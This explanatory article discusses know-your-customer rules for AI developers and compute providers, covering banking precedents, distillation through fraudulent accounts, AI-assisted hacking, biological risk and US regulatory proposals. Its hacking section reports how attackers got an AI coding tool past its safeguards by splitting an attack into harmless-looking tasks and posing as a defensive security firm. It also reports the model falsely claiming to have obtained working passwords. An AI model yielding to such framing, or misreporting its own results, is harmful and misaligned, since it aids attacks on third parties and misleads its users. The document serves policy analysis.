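# Know Your Customer Obligations for AI Developers

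## What are know-your-customer rules, and how could they apply to AI?

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules legally require a business to establish who its customers are, assess the risk they pose and keep monitoring them once they have an account. They apply mainly to banks, and their main purpose is to catch money laundering, in which criminals pass illegal proceeds through the financial system until the money looks legitimate. *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*, an overview by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that administers these rules, divides laundering into three steps. The criminal brings cash into the system, moves it between accounts to hide the trail, and then returns it to ordinary commerce, all of which is easier with anonymous accounts.

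In the AI industry, similar duties could fall on two kinds of company. Model developers, which train AI models and sell access to them, could have to check the people who use their models. Compute providers, which rent out the chips and data centres that AI training needs, could have to check the developers who are their customers. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, describes both arrangements. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out a detailed version for compute providers, starting from the banking rules.

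### How the banking rules grew

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required US banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, identify the people making them and keep records. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting requirement between 1972 and 1985, and banks largely ignored it until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports. Later acts made money laundering a federal crime, outlawed "structuring" (splitting a sum into smaller transactions to stay under the reporting threshold) and introduced the suspicious activity report, which a bank files when a customer's conduct looks criminal.

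A general duty to identify new customers followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act, signed that October, told the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying anyone who opens an account. The Treasury Department's *Customer Identification Programs for Banks, Savings Associations, Credit Unions* (2003) set those standards, and banks had to comply by 1 October 2003. The proposed rule had drawn about five hundred comments. Some banks wanted full discretion to concentrate on risky accounts, while some smaller ones found discretion too open to interpretation and asked for a fixed list. The final rule set the minimum information a bank must collect but let each bank decide much of how to verify it, based on its own assessment of risk.

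Section 326 applies to "financial institutions", which the Bank Secrecy Act defines broadly enough to include casinos, pawnbrokers, travel agents and telegraph companies. A proposed rule would also require issuers of payment stablecoins, digital tokens that hold a fixed value against a currency, to run customer identification programmes, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). AI companies are not on the Act's list, so any such duty on them would have to come from another law or a new one.

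Until 2018, a bank could accept a company as a customer without knowing who owned or controlled it. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) changed this with a rule that applied from 11 May 2018. The rule explicitly required banks to identify the customer, identify the beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a corporate customer), understand the purpose of the relationship, and monitor it. Only the requirement about owners was really new, since banks already had to identify customers and FinCEN regarded the other two requirements as implicit in existing rules.

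Other countries have similar laws because they follow a common standard. The Financial Action Task Force, which the Group of Seven established in 1989, issues forty recommendations that its members write into their own laws. It also publishes a list of countries with seriously deficient safeguards and calls on members to scrutinize customers from those countries more closely.

### A small security firm opens a bank account

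Suppose hospitals pay a company to attack their computer networks and report the weaknesses. One founder owns 55 percent of the company, the other founder owns 30 percent, and an outside investor owns the remaining 15 percent.

US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require the bank to obtain the firm's name, a physical address and a taxpayer number before it opens the account. For an individual customer, it would also need a date of birth. The bank then has a reasonable time to verify the information, for instance by checking certified articles of incorporation, a business licence or a public database. It needs only a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer. Its written procedures must cover what happens when it cannot form that belief, including when to refuse an account, close it or report the customer.

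Next the bank asks about beneficial owners. It must identify each individual who holds 25 percent or more of the firm, directly or indirectly, and one person with significant responsibility for running it. Both founders hold at least 25 percent and the investor does not, so the bank can normally leave him out. For each person it identifies, the bank collects a name, address, date of birth and Social Security number (a foreigner may give certain other numbers). The bank verifies that these people are who they claim to be. National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* (2026) explains that the bank may rely on the customer's statement about who owns the firm, unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on that statement. A criminal who persuades a cousin to appear as the owner could therefore get through this step with genuine documents.

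Banks used to identify and verify a corporate customer's owners every time it opened another account, and they complained that this was costly and told them little. FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) now lets them do so only when the customer opens its first account, when they learn something that undermines the earlier information, or when their own risk procedures call for it. Foley Hoag's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements For U.S. Companies* (2026) describes how FinCEN went further and permanently ended the separate duty of US companies to report their owners to the government. That duty was the official answer to shell companies when Egan and Heim wrote, and without it more depends on what banks themselves ask.

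The bank must also understand what the account is for and draw up a risk profile. The security firm's profile might show monthly payments from a dozen hospitals, spending on salaries and rent, and very little cash. Customers who look riskier get enhanced due diligence, meaning further questions and closer attention, though some banks prefer to close such accounts. The bank then checks the firm against federal lists of known or suspected terrorists and, for sanctions screening, against the Treasury's list of "specially designated nationals", people and organisations with whom Americans generally may not do business.

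The bank monitors the account for as long as it is open. It reports cash transactions above $10,000 whether or not anything seems wrong, and otherwise looks for activity that does not fit the customer's profile. If the firm starts receiving large transfers from companies unrelated to hospitals and sending the money abroad the same day, and the bank finds no innocent explanation, it files a suspicious activity report. eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* directs these reports to the Treasury, and the customer is not told about them. A rule of the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits, gives the bank 30 days to file after it first detects the facts, or 60 if it has no suspect. If a crime is in progress, the bank must also telephone the authorities immediately.

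Finally, a bank must keep a customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes, and its records of how it verified them for five years after making those records. FindLaw's *Nature of records and retention period* gives the same five-year period for all records that this part of the federal rules requires.

A compliance programme supports these steps with internal controls, independent testing, staff training and a named person in charge. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed that examiners judge a programme's design separately from its daily operation. A regulator of AI companies would also have to decide whether to judge the two separately, since a company with sound procedures will still miss some users.

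### The same firm at an AI company

Now suppose the firm wants API access to a developer's model that can find flaws in software. An API is the interface through which other companies' programs send requests to the model. The firm can easily repeat the first steps, submitting the same incorporation papers and naming the same two founders. Egan and Heim make this point about customers of compute providers, who already keep such information for their banks.

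For the risk profile, BlueDot Impact suggests asking customers what they intend to do and what evidence they have that they use risky abilities responsibly. The security firm might show its contracts with hospitals. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is sceptical of broad KYC mandates for AI, imagines more detailed questions, such as how many accounts the customer wants, what share of them it will use for cyber work, and what that work involves. The developer would then keep the customer's logs for at least 30 days, monitor requests and answers for suspicious patterns, and report what it found to law enforcement. It is not settled which agency should receive the reports. Banks report to FinCEN, which specialises in handling such reports. For compute providers, Egan and Heim propose building up a team in the Department of Commerce.

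The comparison with banking becomes weaker at the monitoring step. A bank sees when the firm received money from a hospital and how much. An AI company sees the firm's questions, code and draft reports, which may describe unrepaired security holes in the hospital's network. Cato warns that such logs, collected from thousands of customers, would give a thief or a dishonest employee a list of targets. BlueDot Impact worries more about people who confide in a chatbot as they would in a therapist, because their conversations would then be linked to a verified name. It reasonably adds that such conversations hardly need a model with dangerous abilities, so a duty that covered only those abilities could leave most of them unaffected.

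Seeing more of what customers do does not make it easier for a developer to judge them. Cato gives the example of two users who type the same request to map a network's exposed services, one working for a group of rural hospitals and the other for a ransomware gang. A supporter of KYC would say this is why the developer has to know who is asking. Cato replies that criminals will pose as honest firms. That is a problem for any scheme that relies on customers' own descriptions, but less of one where the developer can confirm a claim with someone else, such as the hospitals. Banks have a similar weakness when they accept a customer's word about its owners.

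Some of the banking rules also depend on features that AI services lack. The $10,000 reporting threshold is clear, but "cyber-related activity" could include anything from an authorised attack to routine software updates, and Cato expects that developers threatened with penalties would report every doubtful case. The 2003 identification rule covers only formal, continuing relationships, so cashing a cheque over the counter does not count as an account. An AI rule would have to specify whether using a free chatbot without logging in counts as such a relationship.

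Banks in most countries follow similar rules, and commenters on the 2003 rule supported uniformity because customers might otherwise seek out institutions with laxer checks. But a user rejected by one AI company can try another that doesn't check identity, or use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without an account.

### Identity, age and nationality

People debating AI accounts often confuse three checks that require different information. An identity check establishes that a person is who they claim to be, so it needs a name and enough other detail to single that person out. An age check establishes only that someone is above a limit such as 18, which a company could in principle learn without learning their name. A nationality check establishes citizenship, which matters when a government wants to keep a technology from particular countries.

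A passport is enough to answer all three questions, which probably explains the confusion, but other documents are not. The US rule for banks accepts photographic identification "evidencing nationality or residence", such as a driver's licence. If the security firm's second founder is a Canadian citizen living in Ohio, her Ohio licence will show the bank who she is and how old she is, but not that she is Canadian.

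Companies are even harder to check, because a firm registered in the United States may have foreign funding or managers. Egan and Heim therefore propose that compute providers look for "strong links to a country of concern". Signs of such links include where the owners live, the ties of the board and senior managers, the origin of internet connections, and large flows of data to or from the country.

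A proposed change to US banking rules would add questions about immigration status to a system that Congress built to establish identity. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes the proposal of 17 November 2026, which would confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it. It would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a beneficial owner's Social Security number. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. The law firm calls these changes politically controversial and advises banks to proceed carefully, since Congress, state authorities or a later administration may examine why they asked. An identity scheme for AI users could similarly acquire new purposes.

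### Where the duty could sit

Compute providers are well placed to check companies that train the largest models. Egan and Heim would apply know-your-customer rules above a threshold of total computing operations. Providers bill by the hour for each chip and can work out the total from that, without reading the customer's code or data. When Egan and Heim wrote, a threshold at the level of GPT-4 would have covered only a handful of models. It is much harder for providers to confirm what the computing is for, because training a model and running one can both use a great deal of it. Developers that use their own chips have no outside provider to check them, and Egan and Heim leave open whether the scheme should cover them.

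A model developer is better placed to see how its models are used because it receives the requests, and it can withhold one dangerous ability while leaving the rest of the service open. It may also be both a customer, when it rents chips, and the company that must do the checking, when it sells access. Google rents out computing power and sells access to its own models, so it could have to check other developers as well as its own users.

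A third possibility is to place the duty on providers of specialised tools. Biological design models, for example, propose new proteins or other molecules, and they can be far smaller than a general chatbot. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some less advanced models already raise concerns about biochemical weapons without needing massive amounts of computing, and that their scheme would not capture them. They would leave such models to other safeguards, because a threshold low enough to include every model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. Checks by a general-purpose developer would also miss these tools if someone else runs them. The duty would then have to fall on whoever offers the tool, possibly a university laboratory with no compliance staff, and it could work only while people need an account to use the tool.

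## What harms are identity checks on AI customers meant to prevent?

People who want AI companies to check their customers' identities usually worry about four kinds of customer: rivals copying a model, hackers, anyone trying to make a biological weapon, and people or firms from countries the company is barred from serving or chooses not to serve. Identity checks could help a company turn away someone it has already banned. Requiring a different verified person for each account would make it more expensive to assemble many accounts and easier for the company to see which ones belonged together. Some people would not attempt a crime under their own name, and investigators would know where to start with those who did.

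Each of these effects is more useful against some harms than others. A distiller needs thousands of accounts, whereas a hacker or a would-be poisoner may need only one. A foreign intelligence service will hardly worry about arrest, but an amateur might.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a competitor distills a developer's model without permission, because the competitor can acquire abilities for a fraction of the time and money the original developer spent.

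Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has made two large accusations of this kind. In February, it accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It later accused people linked to Qwen, the AI laboratory of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, in a letter. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reports that the letter went to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren on 10 June. The table's Alibaba figures come from Freifeld (2026), *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, a Reuters report based on the letter. An exchange is one request and the model's answer, and the averages are calculated by simple division.

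| Accused company | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | no separate figure | over 150,000 | unknown |
| Moonshot AI | "hundreds" | over 3.4 million | at least 3,400 |
| MiniMax | no separate figure | over 13 million | unknown |
| All three (February) | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
| Alibaba (June) | almost 25,000 | over 28.8 million | about 1,150 |

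The Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, so the average account sent about 26 requests a day. A programmer using Claude to write code could send that many in a morning, but together the accounts sent about 640,000 a day. Activity also varied a lot between accounts, since Moonshot's must have been at least five times as busy as the February average.

Reading a single account's requests would not have helped much either. Anthropic gives an example, adapted from prompts it saw repeatedly, that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with real data and "complete and transparent reasoning". Many honest customers might write something similar. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability.

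The laboratories could not sign up directly because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. They bought access from commercial proxy services, which resell it through large networks of fraudulent accounts spread across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned one account, the network replaced it with another. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

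Verification would make those replacement accounts harder to get, because each would need another person or company with plausible documents. A determined buyer could still pay for them. At a hypothetical price of $50 per borrowed identity, 25,000 accounts would cost $1.25 million, which a company of Alibaba's size could afford. If it used only 1,000 accounts to save money, each would have had to send 640 requests a day, and ordinary monitoring would be more likely to notice them. Much of the benefit of verification would therefore come from forcing the same traffic through fewer accounts, which would be of little use to an AI developer that did not also monitor the traffic.

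Verified records would also help a company link accounts, although Anthropic managed this without them. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns, which suggested that someone was spreading the load among them. Data attached to the requests led to specific DeepSeek researchers and, in Moonshot's case, matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic identified MiniMax partly because the timing of its requests matched the company's public product plans. Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the Claude model's release.

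The case for identity checks against distillation therefore rests less on finding out who was responsible than on stopping them earlier. By the time Anthropic named the three laboratories, they had already collected their answers. Checks at sign-up might have prevented some of that, provided they identified the laboratory behind the proxy service. A reseller with genuine incorporation papers would pass a check on its own identity, so the developer would have to ask whose requests the reseller was passing on, much as a bank asks who owns a corporate customer. Anthropic's response included stricter verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it described as the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

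Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own records, although the company says that others confirmed some of its findings. TechInformed's article on the February accusations reported that none of the three laboratories had responded publicly. OpenAI made a similar complaint that month. According to Just Security, it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' outputs. This account is useful support for Anthropic's, but OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek and is not disinterested.

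### Is distillation a public danger or a commercial loss?

Anthropic argues that illicit distillation can harm the public. American developers build safeguards to stop people from using their models to make bioweapons or attack computer networks, and an illicitly distilled model is unlikely to retain those safeguards. Foreign governments could use such a model for military purposes or surveillance, and if its maker released it openly, nobody could control its spread. Anthropic also thinks that distillation weakens US export controls on advanced chips, because laboratories that cannot get enough chips can copy some of the abilities the controls were meant to keep from them.

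A sceptic can accept Anthropic's figures and still think they describe a business problem. The February campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, which Anthropic called Claude's "most differentiated" abilities and which customers pay for. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. In June, Osmonbekov (2026) connected the Alibaba dispute with Anthropic's prospective stock-market listing and with doubts about whether a leading developer can defend its advantage. She also noted that existing export controls do not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation, so Anthropic was asking the government for protection it did not already have.

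Both readings can be true, because something that loses a company money can also be dangerous. But Anthropic has given much less evidence of the danger than of the copying. It counted exchanges but did not measure how much they improved the other laboratories' models, so its claim that those laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on American models goes beyond its published evidence. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. None of the abilities Anthropic listed was specific to weapons, though a model that is good at coding is also more useful to a hacker.

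The commercial motive also affects the argument for a legal duty. Governments had to make banks check their customers partly because a money launderer can be a profitable customer whose crimes hurt other people. Distillation hurts the developer, so it already has a good reason to look for it. A law might still help by making careless companies check too, or by making it easier for companies to warn one another. The public case for compulsory checks is stronger when a customer uses a model to attack a hospital or a bank, because most of the harm falls on outsiders and the developer has less reason of its own to spend enough on prevention.

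### Hacking through an ordinary account

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it had noticed in mid-September. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved a few important steps. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

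Claude's safeguards should have stopped it from helping. The operators got around them by dividing the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and by telling Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests. A check on the customer's business is meant to catch this kind of lie. If the developer had asked for evidence of the firm's contracts, as BlueDot Impact suggests for risky abilities, the operators would have had to invent clients too. A government agency with a front company and a year to prepare could probably do that, so the check would do more to delay such operators and add to their expenses than to keep them out.

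Anthropic attributed the campaign to a state rather than to named people. Several security researchers criticised it for not publishing the technical evidence outsiders would need to test this conclusion. After finding the campaign, Anthropic spent about ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it identified them, warning affected organisations and contacting the authorities.

Someone much less skilled seems to have carried out the attacks on South Korean financial companies that ran from late September to early October 2026. *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), by the US cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, reports that the attacker stole data. CrowdStrike traced the activity to two servers. According to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* (2026), the attacker had left directories on them open, and the investigators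 found the instructions, settings and session histories there.

ARTEX is a free Chinese program for penetration testing, which means attacking a network to find its weaknesses. It connects to a separate AI model, which it uses to decide what to try next. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026) reports that a Chinese security engineer published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2026, with a notice that people should not use it against live systems. The intruder in the South Korean hacks got into a loan inquiry service for brokers at one bank and a mobile work system for employees at another.

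Shinhan Bank said the thief had obtained data on about 25,000 of its customers. Yegaram, a savings bank, reported about 40,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026), while KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank each reported about a hundred. By 22 October regulators had confirmed incidents at 16 companies that exposed the data of roughly 100,000 people, but it is not clear that one attacker caused all of them.

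In *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, Moon (2026) asked Adam Meyers, who runs the CrowdStrike team that investigated, what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to do. "All of it," he replied. The tools found flaws in websites and carried out SQL injection, which tricks a site into revealing or changing the contents of its database. Meyers also said that the attacks succeeded because the systems had hardly any protection. If he is right on both points, either better security at the banks or refusing the attacker an AI account would have stopped him.

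Nobody has publicly established who the attacker was. From the Chinese tool and Chinese-language prompts, CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. The best clue was a request for help with a security researcher's résumé, which gave an age of 26, an education at South China University of Technology and a location in Maoming, Guangdong province. CrowdStrike thought these details probably belonged to the attacker but could not link them definitively. The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) points out that the same user had earlier entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make the person 19. A man who answered a telephone number from CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter. Police had found 28 internet addresses connected with the attacks, most of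 which hid the attacker's tracks, and had not ruled out an organised group.

A verified customer record would have helped the police far more than this, but it is less clear which company should have held it. ARTEX relied mainly on a DeepSeek model, which the attacker probably reached through a reseller. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) adds that the attacker used two more models, the Chinese GLM-5.3 and the American Grok 4.6, through Claude Code. Users can connect Claude Code to other companies' models, so its presence on the server does not prove that the attacker had an Anthropic account, even though several news reports say the attacker asked Claude where to sell the data. An American law on customer checks might therefore have covered only a secondary part of the operation. South Korean police would have needed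 China's help to obtain whatever information DeepSeek or the reseller had.

The attacker needed few accounts, so making each extra one more expensive would have achieved little. Deterrence looks more promising. The attacker left session histories on an open server, and perhaps typed personal details into one of them, so they lacked an intelligence service's skill at staying hidden. A demand for a passport might have deterred them, or sent them to a provider that did not ask for one.

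### Biological weapons

The fear about biology is that a model could give someone with little training the help that would otherwise have to come from a specialist. Anthropic and OpenAI had covered this risk in their safety rules since 2023, but new models led them to apply the stricter safeguards in 2025. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under such safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help a person with a basic technical education make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "high" biological capability, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice do severe harm. Both companies described these steps as precautions.

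Tests of AI models' ability to help with laboratory biology have had mixed results. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) asks about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered 22 percent of the questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered 44 percent of the test. But success on a written test may not carry over to laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either AI models or only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So few people finished in either group that the trial could not detect a modest benefit, and newer models have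 since surpassed the mid-2025 models it tested.

There is still a reason for checks despite this uncertainty, because a single success could kill a great many people. But this argument depends on a small chance of enormous harm, whereas distillation and hacking have already happened.

Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with dangerous pathogens, and most of them work for universities, drug companies or public health agencies that can vouch for them. A developer that checked identities could therefore refuse the riskiest requests from everyone else. It could not do this with computer code, because millions of people need help with that. Knowing a customer's name would be much more useful when a monitoring system flags a worrying series of questions than after an epidemic has started, because the police could visit the person before anything left the laboratory. Without a name,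 the developer could close the account, but the person could open another.

A student who asks an awkward question would come to the authorities' attention in the same way. A developer will see far more curious students than poisoners, so it would need people with biological training to review the alerts before reporting anyone.

### Sanctions and regional bans

Companies also check identities to avoid serving customers barred by law or by company policy. American sanctions already apply to AI companies, as they do to other American businesses. Anthropic also has its own policy of not selling Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms. It attributes this policy to national security, and The Hacker News (2026) quotes it as citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks".

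Of the harms considered here, access by banned customers is the one that identity checks address most directly, because a company cannot enforce a ban on people it cannot recognise. Preventing it also requires the most information. With a customer's real name and address, a developer can check a sanctions list, but it cannot tell that a company registered in Singapore belongs to a parent in Shanghai. For that, it needs to know the beneficial owners, and the February campaigns suggest how easily it can miss them when a reseller is the only customer it sees.

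A suspected North Korean attack shows the difficulty of relying on identity documents. *North Korean hackers used ChatGPT to help forge deepfake ID* (Lee, 2025) reports that a suspected state-sponsored group used ChatGPT to create a fake military ID for an attack on a target in South Korea. The group made the forgery to deceive its target, and there is no indication that it used one to open its account. A picture that can fool someone who receives it by email may not pass a check that reads a passport's chip. But a developer that accepted an uploaded photograph as proof of identity would be relying on the kind of image the group used ChatGPT to make.

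## What are cloud providers asked to check about AI developers?

An AI developer that rents chips becomes a customer to be checked. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both began work on requiring US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, but neither finished that work. The checks that apply today came through export controls on chips. Since 19 November 2026, those controls have covered data centres outside the United States that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries.

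### Egan and Heim's scheme

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned this. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they thought American cloud companies would lose customers and China would be pushed to build its own supply. They also thought renting gave the US more control, since a provider can cut off a remote user at any time but the government cannot recall a chip that has left the country. They therefore wanted providers to identify their largest customers so that the government could restrict particular ones.

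The checks would begin at a GPT-4-level computing threshold. A customer who rented 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days could perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, since each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That is slightly more than outside estimates of what GPT-4 took to train, though the real total would be lower because chips rarely run at full speed.

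Egan and Heim suggest alerts at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. They expect few borderline cases, because training on this scale takes thousands of connected chips and most other customers use far less. Customers also have to negotiate with sales staff to get that many chips. The government would review the threshold regularly, and could lower it if training methods became more efficient or raise it if defences against the harms of AI improved.

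For each customer above the threshold, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, the registered address, a tax number, the company's governing documents, and the names of its directors, board members and senior managers. For key staff and every beneficial owner, it would record any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and an official identification number. A bank opening an account for the hospital-security firm would ask for much less, and would not normally need to know who sat on the board. The provider would check the customer's details against government registries, ask what the computing was for, and look into anyone the customer sublet it to. It would also record each decision to grant or refuse access.

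Providers would have to report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. Besides links to a country of concern, the profile could include unexplained funding, a request for far more computing than the leading models need, or a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which American companies may not export controlled goods without a licence. A report would not automatically end the customer's access. Egan and Heim wanted a separate export rule against supplying above-threshold computing to companies on the Entity List without a licence. They also wanted regulators to be able to order a provider to pause or stop serving anyone who broke the scheme's rules. They did not propose cutting off Chinese companies in general. If safety standards for AI developers became compulsory, the provider could also confirm that a customer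 met them before renting it the chips.

The government would need staff with the relevant expertise. The new unit in the Department of Commerce would draw on FinCEN's experience with banks and on the department's own export-control and technical-standards agencies. It could reward whistleblowers, carry out spot checks and impose penalties large enough to deter violations. Egan and Heim note that the 2024 federal budget allocated $229 million to FinCEN, but they do not estimate what their own unit would cost.

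Egan and Heim acknowledge that customers could get around the scheme. A developer could split a large project among several providers and stay under the threshold at each. Providers could catch this by comparing customer lists, but competition law may restrict such sharing, so Egan and Heim want official guidance on it. They also suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. Shell companies could hide the real customer. Some providers sell "confidential" computing designed to keep them from seeing the customer's data, which would make a customer's stated purpose even harder to verify. Strict American rules could also drive customers to providers in other countries.

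The scheme covers the computing used to develop models but not to run them. That omission has become more serious. A group that downloads an open-weight model can use it without a large training run, and a laboratory that distills a competitor's model may need much less computing than the competitor did. Both could stay well below the threshold.

### Two executive orders and an unfinished rule

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, to counter foreign hackers who rented American servers, used them briefly and moved to new ones before investigators could trace them. The order told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US providers of "infrastructure as a service" to verify the identity of foreigners who opened accounts. These providers rent out processing power, storage and networks on which customers run their own software.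 Commerce asked for comments that September but did not propose a rule for more than two years. Egan and Heim saw the order as a possible foundation for their scheme, with light checks on all foreign cloud customers and full due diligence on those training frontier models.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require cloud providers to report when a foreign customer used their services to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department set its own definition, this meant a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a very large cluster of connected chips. The order also required companies that owned or acquired clusters of that size to report the clusters' location and computing power. This would have covered developers using their own chips, a case that Egan and Heim had left open.

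Commerce proposed a rule combining the two orders on 29 January 2024. Each US provider would have needed a written customer identification programme and would have certified it to the department every year. For a foreign customer, the provider would have collected:

- name and address;
- means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet;
- email address and telephone number;
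- the internet addresses from which the customer used or administered the account, with the time of each visit.

A corporate customer would also have had to name its beneficial owners, including anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the company. The provider would have kept the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, compared with five years at a bank. Although the duty applied only to foreign customers, a provider would have had to collect enough information from every customer to tell which ones were foreign.

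The proposal would have made American providers responsible for the foreign companies that resell their services. Each reseller would have needed its own identification programme, and the provider would have had to give Commerce a copy within ten days of a request. If a reseller failed to run the programme properly, the provider would have had to end the relationship. This would have addressed the problem Anthropic faced with proxy services. But Anthropic's own API would probably have fallen outside the proposal, because a customer who sends questions to a finished model is not running software on rented machines.

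A provider would have had to report a large training run by a foreign customer within 15 days of learning about it. The report would have named the customer, estimated the number of operations, given the expected start and finish dates, and described the chips and the customer's precautions against theft of the model. Most of this isn't in a provider's billing records, so the provider would have had to ask the customer, and a customer with something to hide would have had reason to understate the size of the run.

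The proposal's "special measures" resembled a Treasury power over foreign banks suspected of money laundering. Commerce could have prohibited or set conditions on accounts for particular foreigners or for a whole foreign jurisdiction if it found that hackers there were making heavy use of American cloud services. Every customer in a country might then have lost access to American servers because of one careless reseller.

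Industry groups objected to the rule, and Commerce had not finished it when Trump returned to office. He revoked Biden's AI order on his first day, 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs. His own 2021 order was unaffected, so in principle Commerce could still finish the part of the rule on identity checks without new authority.

California's legislature took up the same idea in 2024. One clause of its AI safety bill, SB 1047, applied to operators of computing clusters that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. When a customer bought enough computing to train one, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer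 intended to train such a model. The operator would have had to repeat these steps each time the customer came back, keep the records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request. It would also have had to be able to quickly shut down whatever the customer was using to train or run models.

Unlike the federal proposal, this clause also covered American customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Egan and Heim had acknowledged a similar weakness in their own threshold.

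### From the chip to the person using it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports of sensitive goods, can make the sale of a chip depend on who will use it. For years it did not apply such limits to renting out access to chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was outside the export regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user.

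In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, the trained parameters needed to run a copy. The rule made training such a model for a foreign company a "red flag", a warning sign that an exporter must resolve before going ahead, because the customer might take the finished weights abroad, which could require a licence. US cloud companies therefore had a reason to ask where customers with very large training runs had their headquarters.

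Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes the rest of the rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for allies and small shipments. In May 2025, under Trump, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The formal withdrawal came in November 2026, so for eighteen months the rule remained law but was not enforced.

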